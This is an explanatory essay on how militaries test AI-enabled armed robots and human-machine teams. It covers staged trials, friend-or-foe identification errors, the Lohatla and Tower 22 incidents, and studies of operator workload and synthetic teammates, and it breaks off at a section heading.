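Testers cannot try every situation. One reason, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), is that a small change in input can greatly alter what an AI model does. Starting is also hard, because people won't trust a system until it has been tested extensively but won't allow that testing until they trust it. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) call this the "trust gap" in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*.

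One way to test spacecraft software is to add realism gradually. The software first controls a simulated spacecraft, then runs on the actual flight processor, then works with real sensors and motors, and eventually goes into orbit. A staged joint trial works the same way, with soldiers and an enemy added. The Pentagon's guidebooks describe methods rather than a fixed sequence, but six stages would cover the main risks.

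#### 1. Operators in simulation

Soldiers from the unit that will receive the robots sit at real control screens while a computer simulates the robots, the ground and the enemy. They can repeat an attack many times a day, with faults that would be too dangerous outdoors. Software can automatically vary the weather, terrain and sensor noise to search for conditions where the robot's behaviour changes sharply, which helps testers choose what to test in expensive field runs.

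The simulation must respond to each decision. Hobbs and colleagues criticise tests that only replay recorded data, because these can't show how a decision affects what happens next. Simulated operators can help screen early designs, but Kulveit and colleagues caution that they probably under-represent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. Simulation also can't reveal problems its programmers left out, such as mud on a lens. The trial should not proceed if operators are unsure who is responsible for a decision to fire, or can't stop the simulated robot in time.

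#### 2. Mixed live and simulated forces

In "live, virtual and constructive" testing, troops in the field, people in simulators and computer-generated forces now take part in the same exercise. A real platoon might cross a training area while its robots exist only on the operators' screens. Testers can see whether delayed or missing messages cause people to act on different understandings of the battle. They can also explore rare and dangerous failures safely.

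But people can't hear a simulated robot or trip over it. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, therefore wants testers to check and update digital models with live data. If the real and simulated parts of the trial show objects in different places, testers should fix that before continuing. Otherwise they won't know whether an error came from the team or the simulation.

#### 3. A field trial with weapons disabled

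Real robots join the platoon, with their firing circuits physically disconnected. The trial can now include problems such as dust, hedges and soldiers walking in front of cameras. Testers log what each robot detected, how it classified the object and what it decided to do. They also record the operators' screens, voices and button presses. As Sparrow and colleagues explain, a bad response can come from faulty perception, poor reasoning or a poor choice of action, and testers can't tell which from the outcome alone. Small robots may lack the space or power for all the recording equipment.

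This stage can't show how people behave around a loaded weapon, since soldiers may stand closer to a robot they know is harmless. Testers should halt the trial if a stop command fails or if they can't explain why a robot tried to fire at a friendly soldier.

#### 4. A force-on-force trial

Next, an opposing force tries to win, with lasers simulating gunfire. It can jam radios, set out decoys or exploit any pattern it notices in the robots' behavior, so it may find weaknesses that the planners never considered. Those weaknesses are harder to explain because no two runs are alike. The lasers are also an imperfect substitute for gunfire, since leaves can block a beam but not a bullet. The opposing force is limited to the tricks it knows, and a future enemy may know others.

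The robots should not advance to live fire if the team makes more wrong engagements than the human-only baseline, or if the opposing force finds a trick that works nearly every time.

#### 5. Live fire

Live ammunition adds recoil, vibration, heat and jams, any of which can disturb a sensor or mechanism. But people have to stay well clear of the muzzle, so live fire usually reveals less about teamwork than the force-on-force trial. A perfect live-fire score shows only that the gun and its controls work. A single round outside the permitted arc, or any firing after a stop command, should end the stage.

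#### 6. Limited release to one unit

One unit then takes the robots on operations. This is already a small-scale deployment, so commanders should restrict what the robots may do. Over several months, testers can look for problems that short trials miss, such as complacent operators, poor maintenance and newcomers who never had the original training. The Department of Defense manual calls for monitoring after release, including ways to detect when the incoming data has changed and to return to an earlier software version.

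One unit is unlikely to encounter very rare errors, and an enthusiastic unit may make the system look better than it is. Wider release should wait if operators have become worse at catching errors, or if the unit has quietly stopped using the robots.

### A worked example: two armed robots and a platoon

Suppose an army wants to give a platoon of thirty soldiers two ground robots, each with a machine gun. The platoon leader marks a zone on a map, and the robots choose and engage targets inside it. Two of the soldiers supervise the robots, each with a stop button. The platoon must clear a farm held by an enemy squad. All figures are invented.

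Two extra machine guns would help any platoon, so the human-only baseline gets two ordinary machine guns, with crews drawn from the same thirty soldiers. Two platoons each attack with and without the robots, in opposite orders, and the layout of the farm changes between runs so that practice doesn't favour either version.

The trial has four scenarios: an attack in clear daylight, an attack through smoke at dusk, a friendly squad entering the zone from an unexpected side, and soldiers carrying a casualty across a robot's line of fire. Organisers also inject faults without warning the platoon. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems calls this "failure path testing". It checks that a system fails in a controlled way when, for example, it receives invalid data or loses its network.

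| Injected fault | Desired response | Result that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|
| A robot labels a friendly soldier as hostile | The operator stops it before it fires | More than 1 planted error in 20 gets through |
| The radio link fails for 60 seconds | The robot stops engaging targets and stays where it is | It engages anything before the link returns |
| A robot's recorded position is wrong by 50 metres | The operator notices that the map and camera disagree, and pauses it | It engages a target outside the real zone |
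| An operator becomes a casualty | Another soldier takes over within 30 seconds | It goes on engaging targets with nobody supervising it |
| The stop button does not work | The operator uses a separate emergency cut-off | The cut-off fails even once |

The organisers fix these limits before the first run and give an independent test director the power to enforce them. For the force-on-force stage, they add a rule that the robots may not cause more wrong engagements per run than the baseline.

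In that stage, the platoons capture the farm in 16 of 20 runs with the robots and 13 of 20 without them, an improvement of 15 percentage points that a demonstration would probably have publicized. But they also make five wrong engagements with the robots and two without, so under the rule the robots cannot move on to live fire.

The gap between five and two could be chance, and more runs would help settle that. The logs may help sooner. If they show that four of the five errors happened in smoke at dusk, while one operator was helping the other, the army could improve the robots' sensors, assign a third operator or limit the robots to daylight. Each change would need another trial, starting from the earliest stage it affects. The guidebook also recommends adding failure cases to the tests that developers repeat after every software change, so that old faults don't return unnoticed.

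### Protecting the participants

A trial can kill people. Sparrow and colleagues expect autonomous systems to be more dangerous on test ranges than conventional systems. They discuss a 2018 collision in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian and its safety driver was unable to prevent it. A person with a stop button is therefore not enough protection for soldiers working near an armed robot.

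The worst accident relevant to such trials happened during a training exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, on 12 October 2007. A twin-barrelled 35mm anti-aircraft gun swung sideways and fired along a line of other guns, killing nine soldiers and injuring fifteen. The defence minister, Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, told parliament that the crews had set all eight guns to manual that day, a mode in which a crew aims the gun at a target and clamps the barrel in place. The gun also had a computerised mode, however, and people have often cited the accident as a warning about robotic weapons.

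The guns stood 20 metres apart, facing ground targets between 1.5 and 2 kilometres away. The gun on the far right stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the others continued. Lekota described this as a normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left and fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second. Another battery had completed the same exercise two days earlier, firing at least 500 rounds from each gun without an accident.

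Accounts of the burst vary widely. The first press report, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), described hundreds of shells. *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) said the burst lasted one-eighth of a second. That would require a single barrel to fire at least 120 rounds a second, far more than such a gun can.

The cause is also disputed. A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the link between the gun's hand-operated drive and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board and the police ruled out negligence and a software fault.

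Richard Young, the head of a defence company that had worked on air-defence upgrades in the 1990s, disagreed. In October 2007 he told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials that decade. He said the test team had put up steel poles and a rope to contain it, but the gun knocked the poles down. He suspected software and rushed testing. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that Young was still sure there had been negligence after the board released its findings. He had seen information suggesting that the end-stops, which physically limit how far the gun can turn, were not in place.

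Young's memory of the earlier trials is weak evidence about what broke in 2007, but his point about end-stops is compatible with the board's finding. A broken pin could explain why the gun was free to swing, but not why nothing stopped it. Outsiders had little chance to check the board's reasoning. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), the minister's spokesman said before the findings were announced that the full report would probably not be published, and an opposition party objected.

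Whatever its exact cause, the Lohatla accident provides little evidence about machines that choose targets because, according to the official account, nobody was using the computerised mode. It is much more useful for learning how to lay out a range. Armed robots need physical stops that still work when the software or the gearbox fails, and nobody should stand anywhere the weapon could point if those stops failed too. After a repair, testers should check a weapon without ammunition before anyone fires it near other people. Manufacturers should have to report failures to every army that uses the same equipment.

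Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reported that a soldiers' union demanded that the army withdraw all similar weapons until independent experts had certified them. The army took the guns out of service during the inquiry. The board recommended redesigning them and testing them operationally before the army accepted them again, about 17 years after they first entered service.

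## How do trials reveal failures to tell friend from foe?

In the invented farm trial, the robots stayed off the live-fire range because platoons with robots made five wrong engagements, while platoons without them made two. To learn why, testers need to know how the team told friend from foe. The score sheet records the same error whether a robot fires because a friend's transponder is broken or because it mistakes a friend's rifle for an enemy's, but the two faults need different repairs.

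### Three sources of identification

A team can identify something from a coded reply, from what a sensor recognises, or from where the object is and how it behaves.

An aircraft IFF interrogator transmits a coded query at 1,030 megahertz, and a friendly transponder replies at 1,090. The operator has little to interpret, because a reply either arrives or does not. But interference and reflections can garble the signal, as the Defense Science Board (1996) noted. An enemy who breaks the code can also fake a reply. The board worried more that such an enemy could send queries and track friendly aircraft by their replies, which is one reason commanders sometimes order crews to switch the equipment off.

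Coded replies are harder to use on the ground. At aircraft frequencies, an antenna small enough for a vehicle produces a beam too wide to single out one tank in a group. A system that the US Army was developing in the 1990s used 38 gigahertz instead, which narrowed the beam to about one degree, still some 17 metres across at one kilometre. For infantry, engineers have built a rifle-mounted laser interrogator and a helmet-mounted transponder. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a Canadian defence research report, notes that such systems generally need a clear line of sight and that dust and humidity can disrupt them.

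Recognition needs no cooperation from the target. For example, spinning engine blades leave a pattern in a radar echo, which a computer can compare with a library of known engines. An image classifier compares a camera picture with patterns it has learned from labelled examples. The result is a probability, and it can be badly wrong if the library lacks that engine or the training pictures didn't include that vehicle under snow. Even a classifier that identifies T-72 tanks correctly every time can't distinguish friend from foe when both sides use them, as Russia and Ukraine do.

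Inferring identity from place and behaviour can be as crude as firing at whatever appears in front, because the enemy should be there. Many tanks had no built-in compass when the Defense Science Board wrote its report, so their crews relied on relative position. Newer "blue-force tracking" systems collect satellite positions from friendly units and show them as dots on a map. An empty patch of map may mean that no friendly units are there, or that a friendly unit's radio has failed. The dots can also be out of date, since Bryant and Smith put the typical delay at several minutes, long enough for a vehicle to have moved elsewhere. Behaviour misleads too, as when the Tornado's approach to its base resembled a missile attack.

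Militaries combine these sources to check each against the others. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition fighter pilots could fire on an aircraft only if it gave no friendly reply, a positive sign showed it was hostile, and an outside source such as a radar aircraft agreed. According to the Defense Science Board, friendly fire brought down no aircraft in that war. But F/A-18s lacked the equipment to meet these requirements, so they could not take part in the air-to-air battle. The Pentagon later planned to spend more than $200 million on interrogators for 450 of them. The coalition could also wait for confirmation before firing because Iraq's air force posed little threat.

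Combining sources helps much less when they fail for the same reason. The Tornado's faulty IFF counted against it twice, once when the computer classified the aircraft and again when the crew querying it got no reply. The crew could easily have taken these as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Firing on a friend and sparing an enemy

A unit that fires more readily destroys more of the enemy and loses fewer people to enemy fire, but it also hits more friendly forces. The Defense Science Board plotted both kinds of loss and concluded that total casualties are usually lowest at a point where some friendly fire still happens. A trial that counts only friendly fire therefore favors systems that hold fire even when doing so raises total casualties. Better identification lets a commander fire sooner at the same risk to friendly forces.

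The drone attack that killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024 at first looked like a clear example of defenders mistaking an enemy for a friend. The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*, quoted two anonymous officials on the preliminary accounts. The officials said that the enemy drone had flown in low while a US drone was returning to base, and that the defenders may have confused the two, so nobody tried to shoot the attacker down.

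The Army's final investigation does not support this. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a copy, from which the Army had withheld more than half the pages. At about 5.31 that morning, a screen in the operations centre showed an unknown object approaching from the south. The crew was watching the American drone land, and the base's powerful surveillance camera was pointed at it too. Nobody assessed the object as a threat, and four minutes later the attacking drone exploded in the living quarters. Crew members told investigators that they had not seen it on their screens. They remembered two objects, which they had taken for birds or thought too distant to matter. The published findings do not indicate that anyone looked at the attacking drone and decided it was American.

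The base also lacked a system that could shoot down drones, because the Army's Middle East command had turned down a request for one four months earlier. It had only electronic equipment meant to disable or divert them. An order to take cover would probably have saved lives, and nobody needed to be sure what the object was to give that order.

Testers who count only friends labelled hostile and enemies labelled friendly would miss a failure like the one at Tower 22, where the crew never made an identification. They should also record which objects nobody assessed and how long each unknown object stayed unknown. They could send in a simulated attacker just as a friendly drone lands, a moment the militants may have chosen because the attacker would be harder to pick out.

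### Why most "hostile" labels can be wrong

Over Iraq in 2003, the coalition flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile engagement. Suppose an air-defence system faces a similar ratio of 4,000 friendly aircraft to every hostile one, and that it correctly labels 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and mislabels only 0.1 per cent of friendly ones as hostile. About four in five of the aircraft it labels hostile would be friendly, even though most people would call a system with those error rates excellent.

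For each hostile aircraft, the system produces 0.99 correct "hostile" labels on average. It also produces 4,000 × 0.001 = 4 false ones. There are about four false alarms for every true one, so a "hostile" label is right only about 20 per cent of the time. The general formula is:

P(hostile, given a "hostile" label) = (H × c) / (H × c + F × m)

Here H and F are the numbers of hostile and friendly aircraft, c is the share of hostile aircraft that the system catches, and m is the share of friendly aircraft that it mislabels.

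Suppose testers evaluate the same system with equal numbers of friends and enemies, which is the natural way to get plenty of data on both with a limited budget.

| | Wartime mix | Trial with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft | 100 | 100 |
| Friendly aircraft | 400,000 | 100 |
| Hostile aircraft labelled hostile | 99 | 99 |
| Friendly aircraft labelled hostile, on average | 400 | 0.1 |
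| Share of "hostile" labels that are right | 20% | 99.9% |

The system is the same in both columns. In the trial, it has about a 90 per cent chance of mislabelling no friendly aircraft, in which case its makers could truthfully report a perfect record. The trial would also give operators a poor sense of how far to trust the system in the war.

A "hostile" label that is right 20 per cent of the time is still valuable, because it raises the chance that the aircraft is hostile from 1 in 4,001 to about 1 in 5. That increase is a strong reason to check the aircraft again, but it is weak grounds for firing.

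For nine in ten labels to be right, the system's mislabelling rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 36,000. Adding a second check may be easier. If a separate sensor confirmed 99 per cent of the correct labels and only 10 per cent of the false ones, false alarms would fall from 4 per hostile aircraft to 0.4, and about 71 per cent of the confirmed labels would be right. However, the system would then miss about 2 per cent of hostile aircraft, twice as many as before. These figures hold only if the second sensor makes its mistakes independently of the first, which would not be true if both relied on the same dead transponder.

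The mix of hostile and friendly aircraft can change within an hour. If 50 hostile aircraft attack while 50 friendly ones are in the air, nearly every "hostile" label is right, and a crew that has learned to doubt those labels may wait too long to respond. Crews need to practise both when hostile aircraft are rare and when they are common, and to know which condition they are in.

Without flying 400,000 aircraft, testers can measure the two error rates separately, then calculate how often a label would be right in the mix of friendly and hostile aircraft that commanders expect. To see how operators cope, they can fill the display with simulated friendly traffic for hours before anything hostile appears. Measuring a rate of mislabelled friendly aircraft as low as 0.1 per cent still takes many friendly passes, so small trials can leave a wide range of possible values.

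### What a revealing trial includes

A trial in which every friend has a working transponder and a familiar uniform mainly tests whether the equipment works when nothing is wrong. To find failures, organisers have to make each source of identification fail without letting participants know which one is affected. Safety staff should know the full test plan, because an operator who is fooled may do something dangerous.

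The easiest failure to test first is a broken transponder. Some friendly vehicles or aircraft should give no reply, and others should reply at first and then stop without their crews noticing. A friendly unit might also carry the previous day's code. If the team fires on any of these friends, testers should be able to tell from the logs whether a person or the machine treated the lack of a valid reply as proof of an enemy.

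Trials can test recognition by including friendly forces that don't look as expected, such as an allied platoon with vehicles the classifier has never seen, or soldiers wearing local clothing over their uniforms. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian research for the army, describes a simulation in which people had to shoot enemy soldiers and spare friendly ones. When friends might have a conspicuous feature that normally belonged to the enemy, participants shot more friends. When the uncertainty was about the enemy's features instead, they shot fewer enemies but no more friends. Organisers therefore need to vary the appearance of both sides, because each kind of uncertainty produces a different error.

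Trials can also test whether a team mistakes an enemy for a friend. The opposing force could drive a captured friendly vehicle, ideally with a working transponder and a valid code. This is a hard test of whether anyone will question a valid reply when the vehicle comes from the wrong direction. A good result would be a request for another check. Teaching the team to fire on any friendly vehicle that behaves oddly would be worse than having it fooled by a captured one.

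Civilians are neither friend nor foe, but they may carry phones, drive the same pickup trucks as the enemy and run towards soldiers for help. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems don't protect them unless they carry transponders, as most airliners do. The Defense Science Board listed four possible outcomes of identification: friendly, hostile, neutral and "don't know". Testers should allow all four, because a classifier that has to choose between "friend" and "enemy" will always mislabel a civilian, such as a farmer with a spade.

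Jamming can cut off or delay the map of friendly positions. Delays are more dangerous because users may not notice that the positions are out of date, whereas they would notice a blank screen. Organisers should test both, and record whether the display shows how old each position is.

The movement of friendly troops is the hardest part of a trial to control. If a squad follows the same scripted route every time, the operators learn it within a few runs. A trial reveals more when squads can move unexpectedly. A squad leader might get lost, stop to treat a casualty or reach the objective ten minutes early. Organisers can give squads a task and let them choose their own routes, though this makes runs harder to compare. They will probably need some fixed scenarios to measure error rates and some free ones to find errors nobody thought to script.

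Trials should also test conditions in combination. A crew may cope with a silent transponder because the position map still works, and with a frozen map because the transponders do. Losing both at once could be far worse than either result suggests. Trying every combination in the field would cost too much, but testers can first use simulation to search for the worst ones.

### Identification exercises

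In the early 1990s, the US armed forces tested whether fighters and ground-based missiles such as Patriot could engage targets in the same airspace. Simulated friendly fire exceeded 30 per cent in some cases. The Defense Science Board did not take the figure literally, and thought it mainly showed that the forces had not practised or refined this complicated procedure enough.

Those results helped prompt the services to create a joint evaluation team in 1994. The team held its first live exercise near Gulfport, Mississippi, in September 1995. In 1999 it brought all four armed services to Fort Stewart in Georgia for two weeks of practice in avoiding friendly fire. The team worked under US Joint Forces Command from 2000. In *Friend or foe?*, Kennedy describes a one-day exercise in the command's evaluation of identification technology. Marine tanks, amphibious vehicles and armed Humvees drove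 into a defended village under simulated gunfire, and it was hard to tell the two sides apart.

Seven years before Patriot crews in Iraq depended on identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, the Defense Science Board urged the Pentagon to spend another $25 million a year on joint identification tests and the organizations that ran them. The board had heard conflicting accounts of how well IFF worked in the field, and it called for a thorough evaluation of the equipment in the laboratory and outdoors.

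A later series, Bold Quest, included allies. Nine nations took part in 2007, and the organisers gave each one results to help it decide what equipment to field. Bryant hoped to use the follow-up, Bold Quest Plus, to check his laboratory findings on how soldiers identify targets. It ran at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in July 2008. But the exercise gave him no way to measure the relevant human performance directly. The forward air controllers, who made key identification decisions, were helping to run the exercise rather than taking part as players, so they produced no data. He cancelled the field study. Other exercises did not suit his purpose either, because most were meant for training and their organisers did not want to change the plan for an experiment.

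An exercise that works well for comparing radios can still fail to measure how often people shoot the wrong target. A joint trial needs to include the people who identify targets in the test from the start and have someone record what they saw and decided.

### Soldiers with imperfect aids

Laboratory experiments can measure these failures more easily but are less realistic. Bryant and Smith adapted a commercial shooting game to compare two identification aids. Their 24 volunteers, a mix of staff and students, guarded a checkpoint while simulated soldiers crossed their view one at a time, and had to shoot enemies and spare friends. Volunteers could tell friend from enemy by weapon, uniform, walk, and whether the soldier was aiming his rifle. Each volunteer did the task with no aid, with a rifle-mounted device that lit up for a friend, and with a handheld map showing friendly positions.

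Participants shot more of the enemies and fewer of the friends with either aid than without one, and there was no significant difference between the two aids.

A second experiment, with another 24 volunteers, tested the effect of a delayed map. Participants first used a map that updated instantly, then one ten seconds behind. With the delay, they still shot more than 90 per cent of enemies, but shot significantly more friends. Telling them about the delay didn't help. When the map became instant again, mistaken shootings fell back to roughly their original level, so tiredness probably didn't cause the increase.

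A plausible explanation is that the friendly soldier has moved since the map recorded his position. At a normal walking pace he covers about 14 metres in ten seconds, so the user sees a figure where the map shows nobody. Even a user who knows the dot is old can't tell from it where the soldier is now.

Bryant and Smith chose ten seconds partly because earlier exercises, including Bold Quest, had used it as a target for timely updates, so a tracking system could have met its technical target and still misled its users. Ten seconds may be good enough for vehicles, which usually keep further apart than foot soldiers, but trial designers would have to test that with the actual users.

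For the thesis *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry*, Kogler had twelve military police soldiers fire live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets with an identification aid on their rifles. The aid was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable, and the soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the aid's reliability and the goggles significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the two effects interacted. Neither significantly changed how many enemy targets they missed, but with only twelve soldiers, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect on misses.

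These two studies suggest that a faulty aid may increase friendly fire while the hit rate still looks good. A trial that reports only enemy targets destroyed would miss this increase.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied whether people know how far to rely on such an aid, in experiments, covered in Bryant's summary, with a simulated version of the rifle and helmet system. They compared how readily participants fired with how readily they should have fired, given the aid's reliability, the proportion of enemies and the seriousness of each kind of mistake. This is a better measure than asking people whether they trust a device, because it shows whether they rely on it too much or too little.

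Participants had trouble estimating how reliable the aid was. They relied on it more when they trusted it more, but their trust did not match its actual accuracy well. They relied on it more appropriately when they were told its true reliability. In a related experiment, a display that combined the identification with its reliability worked better than one that showed the two separately.

This seems to conflict with the finding that a warning about the slow map didn't help. That may be because participants can turn a reliability figure into a rule, such as checking the uniform whenever the light stays off, whereas a warning about delay gives them nothing to use in place of the missing position. Nobody has shown that this is the reason. Either way, a trial should test a proposed warning before an army relies on it as a safety measure.

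The experiments also share the equal-numbers trial's weakness, because Bryant and Smith matched each enemy with a friend who followed the same path. This is good experimental practice, but it doesn't represent a road where almost everyone is friendly or a civilian. They also stressed to participants that stopping the enemy was urgent, because people in pilot studies had been too cautious about shooting friends. The results are good evidence that changing the aid or delay changes behaviour, but they can't be used to predict the rate of friendly fire in war.

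### How often do people get it wrong?

People also make these mistakes without automation. Bryant and Smith cite estimates that friendly fire caused 10 to 15 per cent of casualties in the two world wars, while the Defense Science Board gave a historical range of 10 to 20 per cent of deaths and injuries. All the friendly-fire victims the board counted in the 1991 Gulf War were on the ground. Tanks and other ground weapons killed 23 people, and aircraft killed 11. Friendly fire caused nearly 80 per cent of British casualties in that war.

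These percentages are friendly-fire casualties divided by all casualties, not the rate at which soldiers misidentify targets, so they rise when the enemy does little damage. If an army loses 10 people to its own side and 90 to the enemy, friendly fire accounts for 10 per cent. If a weaker enemy kills only 10, the same 10 friendly-fire losses account for 50 per cent. Older records also missed many cases, because fighting destroyed the evidence or nobody wanted to investigate. Comparing a machine's error rate with the historical 10 or 15 per cent would therefore be meaningless.

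People can misidentify friendly forces even with good information. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a battle in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, when he led a US Army Ranger platoon. After some twenty hours of fighting, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers saw movement through powerful scopes, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two other Rangers. Every source indicated that an enemy was near, but apparently none established that these people were the enemy.

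Ramos thinks that software comparing his sensor feeds might have flagged a contradiction, but he opposes letting a machine make the final decision in close combat. He argues that interpreting a child crouching by a road or a figure at a window takes human judgement, whereas the sky is orderly enough for machines to tell targets apart. He seems too optimistic about the sky. Patriot's misclassifications and the shootdown by the *Gettysburg* both happened there, even though aircraft followed published routes and carried equipment meant to identify them.

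Trials can partly test the first half. A human-only platoon and a platoon with robots could face the same streets, with the same civilians and friendly squads. Testers should give both platoons realistic amounts of sleep and time, because a rested officer at a desk sets an unfairly high standard for a machine. They should also include a platoon that uses the software only for advice, since Ramos would accept that arrangement.

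Comparing friendly fire alone would still be unfair. Suppose the human platoon fires on 2 of 200 friends and fails to fire on 10 of 100 enemies, while the robot platoon fires on 1 friend and fails to fire on 40 enemies. The difference might arise because the robots are set to fire less often. Testers could adjust the robots' classifier threshold until both platoons miss about the same number of enemies, then run the comparison again. If the robots still fire on fewer friends, they are better at telling friend from foe under those conditions.

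A machine's errors may spread differently from a person's. When an exhausted platoon leader makes a mistake, it is a single mistake, but an army may install the same classifier on a thousand robots, all of which may misread the same unfamiliar allied vehicle. Engineers can also correct the software on all thousand at once, which they can't do for human errors caused by fatigue. Testers should therefore report the machine's errors by type of target and situation as well as in total, so that a commander knows which friendly forces to keep away from it until engineers fix the problem.

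## How do trials reveal failures of coordination?

A team can identify everyone correctly and still fail, as the drone and the platoon did in the imaginary attack on the trench. In a coordination failure like this, each member does its own task acceptably but the tasks don't fit together. To trace the failure, testers have to record the messages people and machines send each other, and when they send them.

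### Thirteen soldiers and a mixed formation

In a study dated 30 September 2026, the US Army Research Laboratory had 13 soldiers run a mixed air-ground formation in simulation for two weeks against a human-controlled opposing force. The formation had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles and an aircraft from Future Vertical Lift, the Army's programme to replace its helicopters. The soldiers also shared "launched effects", which DEVCOM Analysis Center's *Report on Human Factors Issues Likely to Affect Air-Launched Effects* (2024) describes as small, cheap, highly autonomous drones launched from tubes.

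According to Military Times, the formation adapted quickly in testing and developed effective ways of coordinating. The soldiers' ratings of their own workload stayed stable as missions became more complex. These results suggest that soldiers can run such a formation without an unsustainable mental burden, at least in the conditions tested.

That is encouraging, but 13 soldiers in one formation are only one team, and another team might have coordinated worse. If the harder missions came later in the two weeks, practice may have offset the extra difficulty, in which case a newly trained crew would find them more tiring. Military Times points out that the study did not show a whole brigade manoeuvring with autonomous systems, and its account does not give the number of machine errors the soldiers caught.

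A companion study from the laboratory looked at autonomous reconnaissance and screening, in which robots watch for the enemy and shield the main force from surprise. It identified trust between soldiers and robots, communications, shared understanding and cognitive load as areas that need more research. It did not measure how often problems in these areas make a mission fail.

An earlier experiment from a larger project at the same laboratory gives more detail. Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, analysed two teams of 14 soldiers, each of which fought ten simulated missions in five days. Every squad of seven had one crewed vehicle and two robotic ones. In half the missions, software told the soldiers when it might help to swap tasks or start a rehearsed drill. They scored the result as follows:

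Cognitive efficiency = standardised team performance − standardised individual workload

"Standardised" means measured in standard deviations from the average, so the two quantities can be compared. With the software, one team's score rose from −0.27 to −0.07 and the other's from −0.70 to 0.00. Members of the second team had known each other less well beforehand, which may be why it gained more, but two teams are too few to rule out other explanations. Drivers and gunners benefited about equally, and commanders much less.

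The efficiency score has a weakness as a safety measure because it can rise even when performance falls. If workload falls by 0.6 and performance by 0.1, efficiency still rises by 0.5. Performance here meant how quickly the team finished the mission, so a gunner who accepts a wrong target without hesitating does not lower it.

### Why stable workload can hide missed errors

Suppose an operator can comfortably check 100 of a machine's labels in an hour. She checks all 100 labels the machine produces in an easy mission, but only 100 of the 200 it produces in a hard one. She reports the same workload both times, even though half the labels in the hard mission go unchecked, probably along with about half the errors.

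A workload questionnaire can't reveal an error that the operator never notices, because such an error adds nothing to the operator's workload. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites research in which operators failed to monitor automated agents when other work peaked. A questionnaire filled in after the mission may not show such a peak, even if it lasted exactly as long as the machine's mistake. Operators also become less alert as a system becomes more automated and seems more reliable, which Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, call the "automation conundrum".

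Some researchers now measure workload with biometric equipment instead of asking people to report it. During a 2026 exercise in the Pacific, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, they used the equipment on battle managers in Guam and F-35 pilots in Japan, and studied how pilots teamed with uncrewed aircraft. Biometric measurements don't rely on people's memory, but a relaxed pilot may have everything under control or may have stopped checking the machine's work. To find out which, testers have to plant machine errors at quiet and busy moments and count how many the team catches.

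### The software pilot

An earlier series of experiments replaced one member of a three-person drone crew with software. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes the task, in which a pilot, a photographer and a navigator fly a simulated drone on 40-minute missions and photograph as many ground targets as they can. Each needs information from the others, so a crew of skilled individuals can still do badly if they share it late.

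Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies teams, led the main project from 2011 to 2016. Its final report is *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016). Two preparatory experiments used only human crews. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, found that crews coordinated differently over text chat than by voice, particularly because messages lagged. They also told some participants that the third crew member, a person, was a synthetic agent. Preliminary observations suggested that participants ignored this "agent" and were terse with it. People's expectations of a machine may therefore cause some of the trouble in a mixed team, even before the machine makes a mistake.

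*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared crews with a software pilot, a novice human pilot and an expert one. Crews with the software did about as well overall as those with a novice, but worse than those with an expert. According to the summary of these results in the review *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, the software volunteered less information and responded more slowly to changes. A test of flying skill alone would have missed both faults.

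*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) examines how crews change over time. In some experiments, the researchers created "roadblocks", unexpected events such as an automation failure, to see whether a crew would notice and work around them. A more recent review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, reports that human-machine teams score significantly lower than all-human teams on coordinated awareness of such situations. Human-machine teams also struggle to reorganise when a problem is new.

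Newer AI is much faster. In August 2025, the US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH 2 in Las Vegas. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) reports that after a follow-up in May 2026, the Air Force officer in charge said early trends again showed much faster decisions, though his team was still analysing the data.

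These results are good evidence that AI can speed up planning, but weaker evidence about whether it helps a crew act together, because a team can choose quickly and still forget to tell the soldiers affected. A current language model could probably converse far better than the 2018 software pilot. The old drone task could test, with very little change, whether it would also warn the photographer in time without being asked.

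### Why failures appear when the script ends

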